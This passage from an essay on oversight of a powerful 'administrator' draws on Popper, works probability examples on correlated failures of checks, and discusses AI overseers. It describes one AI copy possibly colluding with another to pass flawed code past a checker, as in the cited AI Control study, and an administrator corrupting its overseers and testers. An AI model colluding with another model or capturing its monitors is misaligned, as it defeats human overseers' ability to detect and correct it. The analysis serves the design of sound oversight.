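Popper's main test is whether people can dismiss their rulers without bloodshed. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he says the majority need not usually be right when it dismisses a government. He prefers democracy because the evil of dictatorship is certain, even though the goodness of democracy may be doubtful. This test avoids Estlund's problem because nobody has to identify the wisest overseer. Participants could have the right to dismiss their administrator, or its overseer, by a secret majority vote, with a replacement ready so that the reflection can continue.

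Popper thinks that people can judge a government because they have lived under it and felt the effects. Participants may feel no ill effects from an administrator who has steered their moral views. Fixed terms help because they don't require anyone to notice a problem. If a corrupt administrator has a 10% chance of discovery each year, it will stay for ten years on average. A single three-year term cuts this to about 2.7 years, provided the administrator can't choose its successor. But even one year would be too long if the participants took an irreversible step in that time.

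Popper's objection to coalition governments is also a reason to avoid too many overseers. He disliked coalitions because no party is clearly responsible for what they do, so voters end up dismissing nobody. Five overseers with overlapping duties could blame one another. Each needs a separate task, so that people know whom to dismiss when a task is done badly.

### When checks fail together

Several overseers should still be much safer than one, if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that three independent checks each miss a serious bias 10% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a bribe from the body that funds all three, disables them together 5% of the time. The chance that they all fail becomes

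0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The shared cause makes all three checks roughly fifty times more likely to fail together on a given question, raising the risk to 5.1%. Over 20 separate questions, the chance that this happens at least once rises from 2% to about 65%, if the shared cause occurs independently each time. A fourth check would reduce the risk on each question only to 5.0%, while halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

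Extra checks can also block fair briefings. If each of three overseers independently objects to 10% of fair briefings, and any one of them can block a briefing, they will block about 27% of the fair ones. An administrator who benefits from delay might welcome this.

Overseers can miss the same problem for innocent reasons. In the Murdaugh trial, the judge and both sides' lawyers all missed the clerk's remarks because none of them was there to hear them. Overseers who studied at the same universities might all overlook the same objection. Testers can find some of these blind spots by planting biases and recording which ones each overseer misses. If three independent overseers each miss 10% of planted biases, the chance that all three miss the same one at least once in 100 tests is only about 10%. If all three missed the same five, they would almost certainly share a weakness. The tests can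 only find weaknesses that the testers have thought of, so the testers should come from different backgrounds too.

### Whether an AI overseer ends the regress

An AI system might seem a natural choice for the last overseer. It could read every rejected message without getting bored, and it has no obvious use for a bribe. Inspectors could test it on thousands of planted biases before the reflection begins, then freeze the version they tested, which they couldn't do with a human judge.

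But people train an AI overseer, write its instructions and decide when to replace it. Anyone who gave it a hidden loyalty would have captured it before it was put to use. Using an AI overseer therefore shifts the question of who oversees the overseers to its developers and inspectors. This is some progress, because rival inspectors can examine the same fixed version of the system in advance and repeat one another's tests. But it also makes tampering more dangerous, since a single act could affect every environment that uses the system.

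Using one AI to watch another brings back the problem of collusion. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 write computer programs and another copy check them for deliberate flaws. Because two copies of the same model might cooperate, the researchers used several countermeasures. One was to include programs they already knew were flawed, which would expose a checker that let everything through.

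Choosing AI overseers from different companies doesn't make them independent either. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. If two AI overseers each miss 10% of biases, and the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. A person and an AI probably share fewer weaknesses, since a job offer might corrupt the person and a flaw in training might corrupt the AI. But a person who reads only the AI's summary adds very little.

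AI also weakens a check that Popper took for granted. He argued that no ruler has unlimited power, because even a tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen and must make concessions to keep them. A human administrator likewise depends on moderators, technicians and cooks, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An administrator whose environment was staffed entirely by AI would have fewer people to satisfy. Keeping people in some of these jobs could be worthwhile even if machines did the work better, as long as those people could see what was happening and stop cooperating.

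### The weakest premise

Even an honest administrator has so much influence that the need for an overseer is hard to deny, and an overseer could hardly restrain an administrator without some power. The premise that each overseer must be someone new is false, because voters can dismiss the officials who police them. But relying on this is dangerous, as Hurwicz's ring shows, because people who watch one another can also protect one another.

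The weakest premise is that anyone with power needs an overseer, because it ignores how much power they have. Suppose an administrator has a steering power of 0.70. An overseer who can send a briefing back, but not rewrite it, might have 0.15, and testers who only plant biases and keep score might have 0.02. A further body with authority over the testers could easily have more than they do, in which case adding it would make things worse. The chain of oversight can reasonably stop at the testers, as long as outsiders can read the records.

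Stopping there deals with overseers who abuse their power but not with those who fail to use it. An administrator that corrupts both the overseer and the testers gets its full 0.70 back. Adding another layer would help only if the administrator couldn't corrupt it in the same way. It would be better to give the existing layers different funders, AI systems and people to appoint them. Somebody must make the first appointments, just as somebody must write a group's first rules, and that person could become the shared cause of every later failure.
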